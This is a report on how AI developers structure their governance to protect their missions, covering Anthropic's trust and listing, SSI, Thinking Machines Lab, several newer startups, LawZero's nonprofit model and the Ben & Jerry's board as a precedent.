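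The law makes that hard to test, because a company can largely decide for itself how to measure its benefit to society. Quarterly accounts report profits but not the long-term benefit of humanity. Two small precedents, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are publicly traded public benefit corporations, but neither faces a choice between its revenue and a catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare podcast with the governance scholar Roberto Tallarita, accordingly treats the listing as an experiment in corporate governance.

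Mowshowitz thought the prospectus tried to claim a large mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust's membership supports this view. The four trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the economist Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, the trustee with the clearest background in AI safety research, left in 2024.

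A defender could argue that trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so experience running institutions may be more useful to them than technical knowledge. That argument is weaker when the Trust itself has to approve a risk report, because trustees without technical knowledge would have to rely on advisers, and the company they oversee has the most knowledgeable ones.

The Trust's independence also depends on what jobs trustees take after they serve. One trustee reportedly joined Anthropic's management in August 2026. Of the three trustees Fried and Reiter listed in the spring, only Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was missing from Lichtenberg's October list, but the lists alone do not establish that he was the trustee who moved. Trustees own no Anthropic stock so that the share price cannot sway them, but a job at the company can also be worth a great deal. A trustee who hoped for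 such a job would have a reason to avoid conflict with management. Barring trustees from joining the company for some years after they serve would remove that reason. The argument for allowing such moves is that a former trustee might bring the Trust's concerns into management.

Public investors have little influence over any of this, because Class A votes cannot defeat a united group of founders. They can sell their shares, though, and a falling price would matter to employees and to Anthropic, which will need to raise more money. Kahn expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance, and the share price is the most likely source of that pressure.

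### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would add about $110 billion at the same price if they all honor the pledge. The value of both depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

The fund has no ordinary vote because its Class N shares carry none. If it sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert into Class A shares with one vote each, but Class A's total share of the vote stays at 49.9%. Sales by the fund would therefore dilute other public investors' votes without changing the founders' Class F majority or the Trust's board seats.

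OpenAI's foundation holds both the charity's wealth and the power to appoint the company's directors, so the people who decide whether to delay a model also manage a fortune that shrinks if the delay hurts the share price. Anthropic gave the power to the Trust and the wealth to a separate fund. This spares the trustees that conflict of interest, but it also means that the fund's gifts, however large, give recipients no say in how Anthropic builds its models.

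## Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab: two companies founded by former OpenAI leaders

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and eventually shared power with an outside trust. Two later founders from OpenAI's leadership gave no power to an outside body, as far as the public record shows. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, seven months after he helped fire Sam Altman. He made a promise about how the company would work. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. According to press reports, the company was set up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and gave her enough votes to outvote the rest of the board.

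### What was known about OpenAI at the time

Both founders chose their structures before OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, so neither was reacting to its terms. When Sutskever announced SSI on June 19, 2024, a nonprofit still managed OpenAI's business, and OpenAI did not publish a plan to change that until six months later. As a former member of the nonprofit's board, he knew how hard it had been for the board to enforce its decision to remove Sam Altman.

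When Murati's Thinking Machines Lab launched on February 18, 2025, OpenAI's plan for a PBC without nonprofit control had been public for more than seven weeks. The next day, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as borrowing an idea from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, because it was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit board to keep control out of investors' hands. Murati's company ended up with a version of both the PBC structure and the special voting rights. But special votes for founders were already familiar in Silicon Valley, and she does not seem to have said publicly that OpenAI's plan influenced her.

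### Sutskever's promise

The other founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI's founding statement committed it to "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). The company planned to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it claimed its business model would insulate safety from "short-term commercial pressures".

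The reasoning is that a company selling a chatbot has customers to keep and rivals to match, so it loses revenue and market share with each delay for safety testing. A company with nothing on sale avoids those losses and doesn't have to divert researchers to product features. Sutskever made the last point in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and assign much of their staff to engineering and sales. He said this leaves them with a research budget closer to SSI's than the headline figures suggest. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total.

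A company without revenue avoids pressure from customers but depends entirely on its investors, a weakness in the plan that Sutskever does not address in his argument. In its founding statement, SSI deals with this by describing the investors as "aligned" with the goal, but it has not published the contracts that would show whether they are bound to be patient.

### SSI's legal form

SSI is a corporation, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether it is a PBC. Its founding statement doesn't specify a legal form, and Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a listing of its US trademark applications, describes the owner only as a corporation, which could include a PBC. SSI has not published its charter, which would settle the question. If it is incorporated in Delaware, as most venture-funded American startups are, anyone can buy a copy from the state, as Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's.

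Safe Superintelligence is probably a conventional company. Reports of its launch and funding do not call it a public benefit corporation, and its founders would have had good reason to mention a legal duty to the public, especially since their whole pitch was safety.

If that is right, nothing in SSI's legal form enforces the promise. SSI can edit the statement on its website without a vote, and a court would probably let the directors either keep to the plan or release a product next month.

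### Billions of dollars from suppliers

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. On its website, Safe Superintelligence (2025) lists the investors as the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel, and NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with the investor Nat Friedman. Google's parent, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia had also invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. By November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

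On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment in SSI and a partnership that would give it about ten times as much computing power. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. That would bring the total to about $8 billion, roughly consistent with the more than $7 billion reported in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The same article gives a valuation of $32 billion, but SSI was already seeking that valuation in 2025, and neither company has disclosed the valuation at which NVIDIA invested.

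Alphabet and Nvidia are unusual investors because they also sell the equipment SSI needs. SSI relied mainly on Google's chips until the Nvidia deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. A supplier can profit from SSI's chip spending long before SSI has anything to sell, so it may be willing to wait longer for a product than a venture fund, which typically has to return money to its backers within about ten years. But a supplier gains most when SSI builds bigger systems sooner, so moving "as fast as possible" suits it well, and it has less reason to insist that safety stay ahead.

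Nobody outside a small circle can check whether SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities. By July 2026 the company had released no notable models or research papers. Nvidia invested after what it called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, so a major investor has seen work that the public, other safety researchers and regulators have not.

### Gross leaves, and the plan becomes a "maybe"

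Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever told Patel that the offer came while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said he refused it, but that Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross, who was then chief executive, left on June 29 and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Patel asked whether a co-founder would leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross got a lot of cash from the move and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

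SSI's refusal to sell to a very wealthy buyer is the best evidence that its promise is meaningful. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"* reports that Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI would stay independent. The refusal is weaker evidence about SSI's governance. Sutskever described it as his own decision, which suggests that he had the last word, but his voting rights are not public. It is also not known whether investors wanted to sell. They may have expected to make more by waiting.

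Sutskever's view of the plan had changed by that November. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first, he answered "Maybe". He still saw value in staying out of what he called the rat race. One of the two reasons he gave for possibly changing course was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person, and few investors would fund a company without revenue for 20 years.

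The second reason was safety. Sutskever had come to believe that people cannot imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and that governments and companies will take the danger seriously only after seeing it. Patel added that aircraft and Linux became safer because people used them, found the failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually, so the open question was what SSI should release first.

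If Sutskever is right, releasing an early model could serve the mission better than holding it back, which makes it harder to criticize SSI for not making its promise binding. If the founders had written "no products before superintelligence" into the charter in 2024, they would have locked in a method that Sutskever began to doubt within about eighteen months. They could instead have bound the company to its aim and left the method open, for example by becoming a PBC whose charter named safety, or by giving an outside body a say over releases. SSI seems to have done neither, so if it launches a product, outsiders will not be able to tell whether its leaders sincerely changed their minds or gave in to investors.

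SSI may already face pressure from investors. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported in late August that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, though it did not name its sources for this. It also reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected a first model within days. No launch seems to have followed. A month before the article, the Nvidia announcement still described SSI as having one goal and one product.

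### Thinking Machines Lab's unpublished purpose

Thinking Machines Lab has released and sold products. When the company launched, eWeek reported that Murati had set it up as a PBC, and Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* gives the same form. The company has not published its charter, so the public evidence comes from these secondary accounts, which nobody seems to have disputed.

The charter's statement of purpose is therefore unknown. If the company is a Delaware PBC, the public benefit it named is on file with the state. What the public has are descriptions of the mission, which carry no legal weight and have changed:

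- At the launch, eWeek reported that the aim was to make AI systems more accessible, understandable and customizable. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) added that the company wanted to be open about its work, without necessarily making its models open source.
- In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gave the mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

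The two are compatible, and the company went further on openness than it first committed to. Inkling is its first open-weights model, so anyone can download the model's internal numbers, run it and adapt it.

Thinking Machines Lab's mission conflicts with profit less often than SSI's does. The company runs a platform for customizing models, so making AI more customizable serves both its mission and its business. A conflict would be more likely if a free model took customers from a paid one, or if a model became dangerous enough that the company had to choose between openness and caution. PBC law would allow the directors to decide either way, so the outcome would depend on who controlled the board, which is currently Murati.

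### How Murati can outvote the board

In May 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed two reports by The Information about Thinking Machines Lab's first big funding round. According to these reports, Murati would be able to win every board vote, and the founding team would hold supervoting shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. The company declined to comment, and the documents are not public. Fortune's article appeared three days before OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, so the arrangement cannot have been a response to that decision.

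Directors usually have one vote each, but Delaware law allows a charter to give one director more. On a board of five, for instance, a charter could give Murati five votes and the others one each, so she would win five to four even if all of them opposed her. The exact formula for her votes is not known. This right would let her approve a budget, a product release or a new chief executive without any other director's support.

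The supervoting shares give their holders extra votes on stockholder decisions, such as electing directors or approving a sale. At 100 votes a share, holders of just 1% of the stock have slightly more than half of the votes. In a company with 1,000 shares, ten supervoting shares would have 1,000 votes and the other 990 shares would have 990. At SpaceX, where the special shares have ten votes each, the holders need about 9% of the stock for a majority. The Thinking Machines founders could therefore sell or give away nearly all their stock and still decide a stockholder vote, provided they voted together.

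The investor Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Fortune that this kind of board control is rare and unlikely to spread, because investors would not agree to it. His main objection was that it defeats the purpose of a board, which is to check major decisions. The other directors would have no effective say even in a sale of the company. Anthropic's Class F stock, by comparison, gives its founders a majority of the stockholder vote but leaves them a minority on the board.

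Murati's investors agreed to her extra votes. By July 2025 she had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, with Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Jane Street taking part. A defender could say that her control protects the mission from these investors, and that a board with ordinary powers might vote to sell to the highest bidder. Murati also still has the legal duties of a director. If she used her extra votes to enrich herself at the company's expense, stockholders could sue, and Delaware courts examine a controller's dealings with her own company more strictly than an ordinary business decision. They would defer much more to a judgment about the mission that brought her no personal gain.

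### What she has done with the control

No public account describes a vote in which Murati overruled her board, but private companies rarely disclose such votes, so one may have happened. Directors who know they would lose may also choose not to vote against her.

Most boards would have approved the company's large decisions since then. NVIDIA announced a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab and a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of its computing systems for the company, roughly the power demand of a very large data center. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion. At that valuation, the 2% stake stockholders need to sue over a private PBC's balancing duty would be worth about $800 million.

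Despite Murati's control of the company, its first chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Fortune (2026) explained that young AI labs can offer shares that may one day be worth billions, but struggle to match the cash that OpenAI, Google and Meta pay. Employees may also see a startup's stock options as riskier than an established company's.

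It is not public whether the founders who left Thinking Machines Lab kept their supervoting shares. If they did, people who now work for OpenAI could have a large say in a competitor's stockholder votes. Companies usually convert such shares into ordinary ones when the holder leaves, which would concentrate the remaining votes in fewer hands, including Murati's.

Murati returned to public view in June 2026 after 18 months away. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she reflected on Altman's firing and argued that AI has too few structural checks. If the 2025 reports are accurate, her own company has less of a check on its leader than OpenAI had on Altman. She could still be sincere while keeping voting control, since a founder may think that government rather than investors should supply the checks.

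### If the founder left or changed course

The two arrangements can be compared by what would be left of the mission without the person who set it:

| | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Probably conventional; charter unpublished | PBC, according to press reports; charter unpublished |
| What protects the mission | Sutskever's stated plan | Murati's board votes, the founders' shares and the PBC duty |
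| If the founder left | No known legal duty to the mission would remain | The PBC duty would remain; who would get the votes is unknown |
| If the founder changed course | Nothing to amend | An amendment that the founders could probably pass themselves |

Sutskever's departure from SSI would probably end the plan in its present form. Investors paid so much because of his research ideas, and he was the one who turned down Meta. If SSI is a conventional company, the remaining directors would have no duty to wait for a safe superintelligence. They also could not easily refuse a very high bid in favor of a more cautious buyer, just as Twitter's directors could not easily refuse Musk's.

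At Thinking Machines Lab, the PBC duty would still apply if Murati left, and her successors could cite it to justify rejecting a higher bid. Their decision would depend on whether her extra board votes belonged to her personally, in which case they would lapse, or to a seat that someone else could fill. If they lapsed, each director would have one vote and the investors' representatives would have much more influence. Anthropic settled this kind of question by setting in advance the conditions under which its founders' share disappears, and it had to disclose them when it listed, which a private company doesn't have to do.

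Both companies' missions are harder to protect if the founder has a change of mind, because the founder is supposed to guard the mission. Sutskever can change SSI's plan without anyone's vote, and he had already begun to do so in his interview with Patel. Murati would need to amend the charter to drop Thinking Machines' PBC status, but she could carry the board vote alone, and the founders' shares could supply the stockholder majority. Her investors may have negotiated a veto over charter changes, as venture investors often do, but they would be more likely to use it to block a costly commitment to the public than to block the removal of one.

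SSI's promise has the practical advantage of being specific, so outsiders will notice if the company abandons it by selling a model that falls short of superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab could amend its stated purpose without the public noticing, because the public has never seen the original. Its open models offer a different kind of protection, since Murati's successors could stop releasing them but could not take back the copies of Inkling that people have already downloaded.

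## Frontier startups founded or first funded since 2025

Most founders who raised their first large sums in 2025 and 2026 came from Google rather than OpenAI, and they have disclosed even less about their companies' structures than Sutskever and Murati did. Of five well-funded newcomers, one calls itself a PBC and one is a British private limited company. The other three have not disclosed whether they have any legal duty to a mission.

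### What five newcomers have disclosed

| Developer | Founded | Place of incorporation | Legal form | Who controls the board | Money raised | Mission in the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Early 2024, first funded March 2025 | Not disclosed; based in Brooklyn | Corporation; PBC status not disclosed | Not disclosed | About $4.6 billion | Not disclosed |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | $1.07 billion | Not disclosed |
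| Humans& | About October 2025 | Not disclosed; based in California | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About $500 million | Not disclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 19, 2025 | England and Wales | Private limited company | Not disclosed; two directors in mid-2026 | At least $1.1 billion | None reported |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Not disclosed | PBC | Not disclosed | $1.2 billion | The form requires one; wording not disclosed |

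Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, started Reflection AI. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, dates the startup's first funding to March 2025 and its latest round, which valued it at $27.5 billion, to March 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes Reflection AI as an American answer to DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of open models. Reflection AI's *Lobbying Registration* (2026) gives its legal name as "Reflection AI, Inc.", which makes it a corporation. It could still be a public benefit corporation (PBC), because Delaware lets a PBC leave that term out of its name if it tells the people who buy its shares.

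For Periodic Labs and Humans&, the best public documents are announcements by the law firms that handled their funding. Wilson Sonsini (2025) advised Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific discovery. Its founders are Ekin Dogus Cubuk, from Google, and Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI. Two partners at the same firm had helped design Anthropic's Trust, so Periodic Labs had unusually good access to advice on that model. Goodwin (2026) advised Humans&, which is training models to collaborate better with people. Former Anthropic, xAI and Google researchers founded it, as Bowden (2026) reports in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, so some of them had worked inside a company with a mission structure. (The valuation in the article's text is $4.48 billion, close to Goodwin's figure.)

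None of this means that Periodic Labs or Humans& is a conventional company, because public accounts can lag behind a company's legal structure. Anthropic wrote its Trust into its charter in the spring of 2023 but did not describe it publicly until that September. Conversely, the press kept calling xAI a benefit corporation for more than a year after it had stopped being one.

The dates also limit how much OpenAI's example could have influenced these startups. Reflection AI is older than OpenAI's first restructuring plan. Periodic Labs announced its seed round, its first major funding, four weeks before OpenAI published its final terms, and Humans& started at about the time of that announcement. Only Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop certainly took their first legal form after the final terms came out. Still, an American startup normally amends its charter whenever it creates a new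 series of preferred stock, and it can add a public benefit in the same filing. Reflection AI had such an opportunity in March 2026, five months after OpenAI published its terms.

### Discovery Loop's promise of speed

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes it as a PBC that aims to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". The company had 43 people at the time and had just raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Alphabet also invested, as did more than 200 individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

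If Discovery Loop's charter repeats Dean's wording, it will affect decisions differently from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Suppose a director wants to hold back a powerful model for three months of testing. Anthropic's named benefit includes responsible development, which supports the delay. Discovery Loop's would favor release, so the director would have to rely on the PBC's separate duty to consider people its conduct affects. Discovery Loop's purpose would constrain investors more when speed and profit conflict, for example if directors wanted to publish a discovery that they could have patented.

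Dean gave no reason for choosing the form and did not mention OpenAI. By August 2026 the PBC had become familiar among AI developers, and Anthropic was preparing to list as one, so he had several possible models. His investors' requests are not public. He called the round "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than the company sought, so the form did not deter them.

### Ineffable Intelligence and its government investor

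David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, registered Ineffable Intelligence three weeks after OpenAI completed its recapitalization. BusinessCloud calls the London company's $1.1 billion seed round a European record. Ineffable wants to build a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human-generated data.

CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, which copies the British register, lists the company as a private limited company, the usual form for a new business in Britain. That doesn't fully settle whether it has a mission. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders), while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. If the company also has other purposes, the directors must pursue those too. A British founder can therefore write a public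 purpose into the articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter, without choosing a special form.

The articles of British companies are free to read on a public register, and no published account of Ineffable's articles mentions such a purpose. In mid-2026 the register also listed one controlling owner. Ineffable probably has other shareholders, because the list includes only those with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or a comparable degree of control.

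Ineffable has an unusual investor in Sovereign AI, a British government fund. The fund says it invested because of Silver's research record and the prospect of new science and technology (Sovereign AI, 2026). When Britain privatized companies in the 1980s, it often kept a "golden share" with a veto over changes of control. A government could use a similar share to stop the sale of an AI developer or to require safety testing. Whether the fund asked Ineffable for anything like this has not been made public. If it did, the protection would last only as long as ministers were willing to use it.

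### Why startups usually choose the ordinary form

Most AI startups don't have a mission structure. The Information's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* found that only 4 of 96 American startups in its database of generative AI companies were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, blamed the "friction" that such structures create for investors. The analysis is undated, but it still treats xAI as a benefit corporation, so it predates most of the companies in the table.

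Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, explains the source of that friction in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). The venture fund that leads each big round usually gets a board seat, so a board that the founders control at first tends to become evenly split between founders and investors, with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept. Investors may later hold a majority. They also negotiate vetoes over major decisions. They want these rights because the founders know far more than they do about whether the technology works, and a board seat lets them find out before they invest again. If an outside trust elects most of the directors, founders and investors can bargain over only the remaining seats.

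The standard stock protects investors when a company disappoints. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists Periodic Labs' $750 million round of 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, so the new investors bought 10%. Their preferred stock has a "1x liquidation preference", which entitles them to their money back before holders of common stock receive anything. Leaving aside earlier investors' rights, two possible sales show the effect:

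- If a buyer paid $3 billion, a 10% share would be worth $300 million. The investors would take their $750 million back instead, and everyone else would divide the remaining $2.25 billion.
- If a buyer paid $20 billion, the investors would convert their preferred stock into common stock and take 10%, or $2 billion.

In the cheap sale, founders and employees take the whole loss, so they and the investors may disagree about whether to sell. Venture funds therefore bargain over who can block or force a sale. An outside body with a veto adds another decision-maker, whose choices investors can't predict. Weiss expects funds to demand a lower share price in return. A company raising $500 million would give up about 11% of its stock at a $4.5 billion valuation and about 14% at $3.5 billion.

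A cap on profits does more damage, because venture funds depend on rare, very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups and 19 of them fail. The last one must return $200 million, or 20 times the investment, before the fund earns any profit. With a cap of 20 times, this fund could at best break even, and a lower cap would guarantee a loss. OpenAI's old structure capped its first investors at 100 times their money, and Microsoft's 2019 investment reportedly had a cap of 20 times. Some critics thought caps this high hardly constrained anyone, which may be why OpenAI could raise money under them.

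Employees also care about the upside. Startups pay below-market salaries and make up the difference in stock that could become very valuable, so if the stock's value is capped, they have to pay higher salaries and have less money for research.

Startups can also raise money faster as ordinary corporations. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group, publishes a model charter, and a study that Weiss cites found that 85% of startup charters filed in 2022 were based on it. Lawyers on both sides already know the document. A fund may meet dozens of startups for each one it backs, so it has little time to study an unfamiliar structure. An ordinary corporation is also ready for a stock-market listing, while a limited liability company, the form OpenAI once used for its business, would usually have to convert first. Many venture funds avoid limited liability companies because owning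 part of one can require tax filings from the universities and charities whose money they invest.

### The PBC is a smaller departure

Few of these objections apply to a PBC. It issues the same preferred stock and pays the same taxes as an ordinary corporation, and it can list its shares. Adding a purpose clause requires only modest changes to the model charter. Yet PBCs are rare even outside AI. A 2021 study by Michael Dorff and colleagues, which Weiss cites, counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, when venture funds made about 50,000 investments. Weiss reports that researchers mostly blame legal uncertainty, since courts have rarely interpreted the directors' duties. *AI Governance*, a blog post by the venture fund Variant, makes the same complaint after the dismissal of Musk's suit against OpenAI left founders with no ruling on whether a company's mission is binding.

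Weiss doubts that founders gain much from the PBC, since directors of an ordinary company can already defend most spending on safety as good business. Investors in startups also rarely sue, because a reputation for suing founders would lose them future deals. Founders who want stronger commitments can write them into contracts, for example by giving a safety-minded shareholder a veto over certain decisions.

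This argument holds as long as the directors can claim a business reason. Variant gives an example of directors who could not. The controllers of the classified-ads site craigslist adopted a "poison pill", a measure that dilutes anyone who buys more than a set stake. They wanted to protect the site's culture of community service from eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010 a Delaware court struck the measure down, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a culture at shareholders' expense. PBC directors would have had a much better defense, but an AI developer would need it only if it wanted to say openly that it was putting the public ahead of its shareholders.

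Weiss also expects an unusual structure to be less of a drawback when investors badly want to get in. Anthropic's first round was $124 million when the median for that stage was $11 million, and its second was $580 million against a median of $23 million. Investors competing for such a company accept terms they would refuse from a typical startup. The five newcomers are in a similar position. Humans& was three months old when it raised about $500 million, and one of its co-founders, Georges Harik, helped lead the round. Founders with that much bargaining power could probably have a public purpose if they asked for one, as Dean does. If Humans& or Periodic Labs turns out to be a conventional company, the founders' preference or habit will be a better explanation than pressure from investors.

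That power may not last, since OpenAI's investors pushed harder against its structure as its need for money grew. Founders who want a mission structure therefore have the most to gain by settling it early.

### Two small companies that borrowed from Anthropic

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the October 2025 arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". No new frontier developer is known to have copied it, or to have created a trust like Anthropic's. One reason may be that OpenAI's foundation already existed, while a new company would have to create a charity and then choose to give it control. It may also be too early to judge, since Anthropic added its Trust to its charter about two years after its first major funding round, and most of the new companies are younger than that.

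Luthien, a small AI safety startup that does not build frontier models, has the closest imitation of Anthropic's Trust. In 2026, it announced that it was moving from a nonprofit to a Delaware PBC. Its charter provides for a "Class M" director elected by an outside "Mission Guardian Entity," an arrangement the founders describe as similar in spirit to the Trust. They have postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Until someone fills the seat, the mission depends on pledges that both founders signed and on their shares, which carry seven votes each. With those shares, the founders could hold a majority of the votes while owning slightly more than an eighth of the stock.

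Luthien's founders explained their choice of structure more openly than any of the larger companies did. They had joined a startup program that accepts only for-profit companies, they were still waiting for the IRS to rule on their charitable status, and they thought grants arrived too slowly for a fast-changing market. They did not give OpenAI as a reason.

Luthien named another model, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior and announced its move to a public benefit corporation on January 20, 2026. According to Luthien, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats" for independent directors. Those directors would hold a third of the votes on a board of three or six, and less on a board of four or five, which would have only one mission seat. They would need other directors' support to win a vote, whereas Anthropic's Trust can elect a majority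 of Anthropic's board.

Apollo also hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, and the new company paid the nonprofit a fair market price for it. OpenAI had faced the same valuation problem on a far larger scale. Apollo's nonprofit continues and aims to support the wider field, but it does not control the company the way OpenAI's foundation controls OpenAI.

### LawZero: a laboratory without investors

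Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, launched LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025, a month after OpenAI said that its own nonprofit would keep control. LawZero said the nonprofit form would help insulate its work from "market and government pressures, which risk compromising AI safety". Bengio is the only founder since 2025 known to have pointed to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that he doubted commercial labs like OpenAI would stay true to their original missions. The Decoder adds that he noted OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling very powerful AI.

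The nonprofit form addresses the concern about markets, because no stockholder can demand a product, replace the board to get one or sell the organization to the highest bidder. It protects much less against governments, which can regulate a nonprofit like any other organization and may be among the few bodies able to lend it large amounts of computing power. LawZero also depends on donors, who cannot vote but can decline to give again. A nonprofit with a few large donors may be as sensitive to that threat as a company is to the same threat from its investors.

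LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also led Anthropic's first major round, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months with a staff of 15, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. At that rate, LawZero would spend roughly $20 million a year and use up the initial funding around December 2026. By January 2026, its backers also included the Gates Foundation, according to Fortune (2026). That month, LawZero announced a board led by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. The board also included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic named as a trustee the same month. Its priorities for the year included fundraising and a strategy for computing power, according to a LawZero release republished by Content Engine.

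Both priorities are urgent because LawZero's budget is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Its starting money would have lasted about 17 hours at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX. Fame does not explain the gap, since Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, raised $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun could offer investors a share of a company valued at $3.5 billion, while Bengio can offer donors only the work itself. Even ten times LawZero's starting sum would be a quarter of what Discovery Loop raised in its first round.

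LawZero's plan partly avoids the need to compete. It wants to build a monitor that estimates the probability that another AI agent's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The monitor wouldn't have to write software or run a business as well as the agent, though it would have to understand what the agent is doing, which probably gets harder as agents improve. LawZero could greatly cut its costs by starting from an open model that another developer has already paid to train. But it would then rely on the commercial companies it was founded to be independent of, both for the model and for permission to block their agents.

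## How mission structures have held under pressure

Most mission structures at AI developers are too new to have faced an open conflict between mission and money. Two boards have been through one, and both lost: the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, from 2021, and OpenAI's nonprofit board, in November 2023. Very few lawsuits have tested how binding the PBC form is.

### The Ben & Jerry's board

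Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it as a business with progressive politics. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted a board that it could not control. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, the other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

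The merger documents gave the board primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could block any use of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and had the right to appoint the chief executive. All the staff answered to the chief executive, so the board could object to decisions but had no employees to carry out its own.

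For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would hurt the local economy and contradict the mission, and Unilever dropped the plan.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A businessman named Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop those sales. In July 2020, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, the board told management to plan an end to distribution in the Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

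On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022, but that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had included that last part against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC the same day that the statement did not reflect its position.

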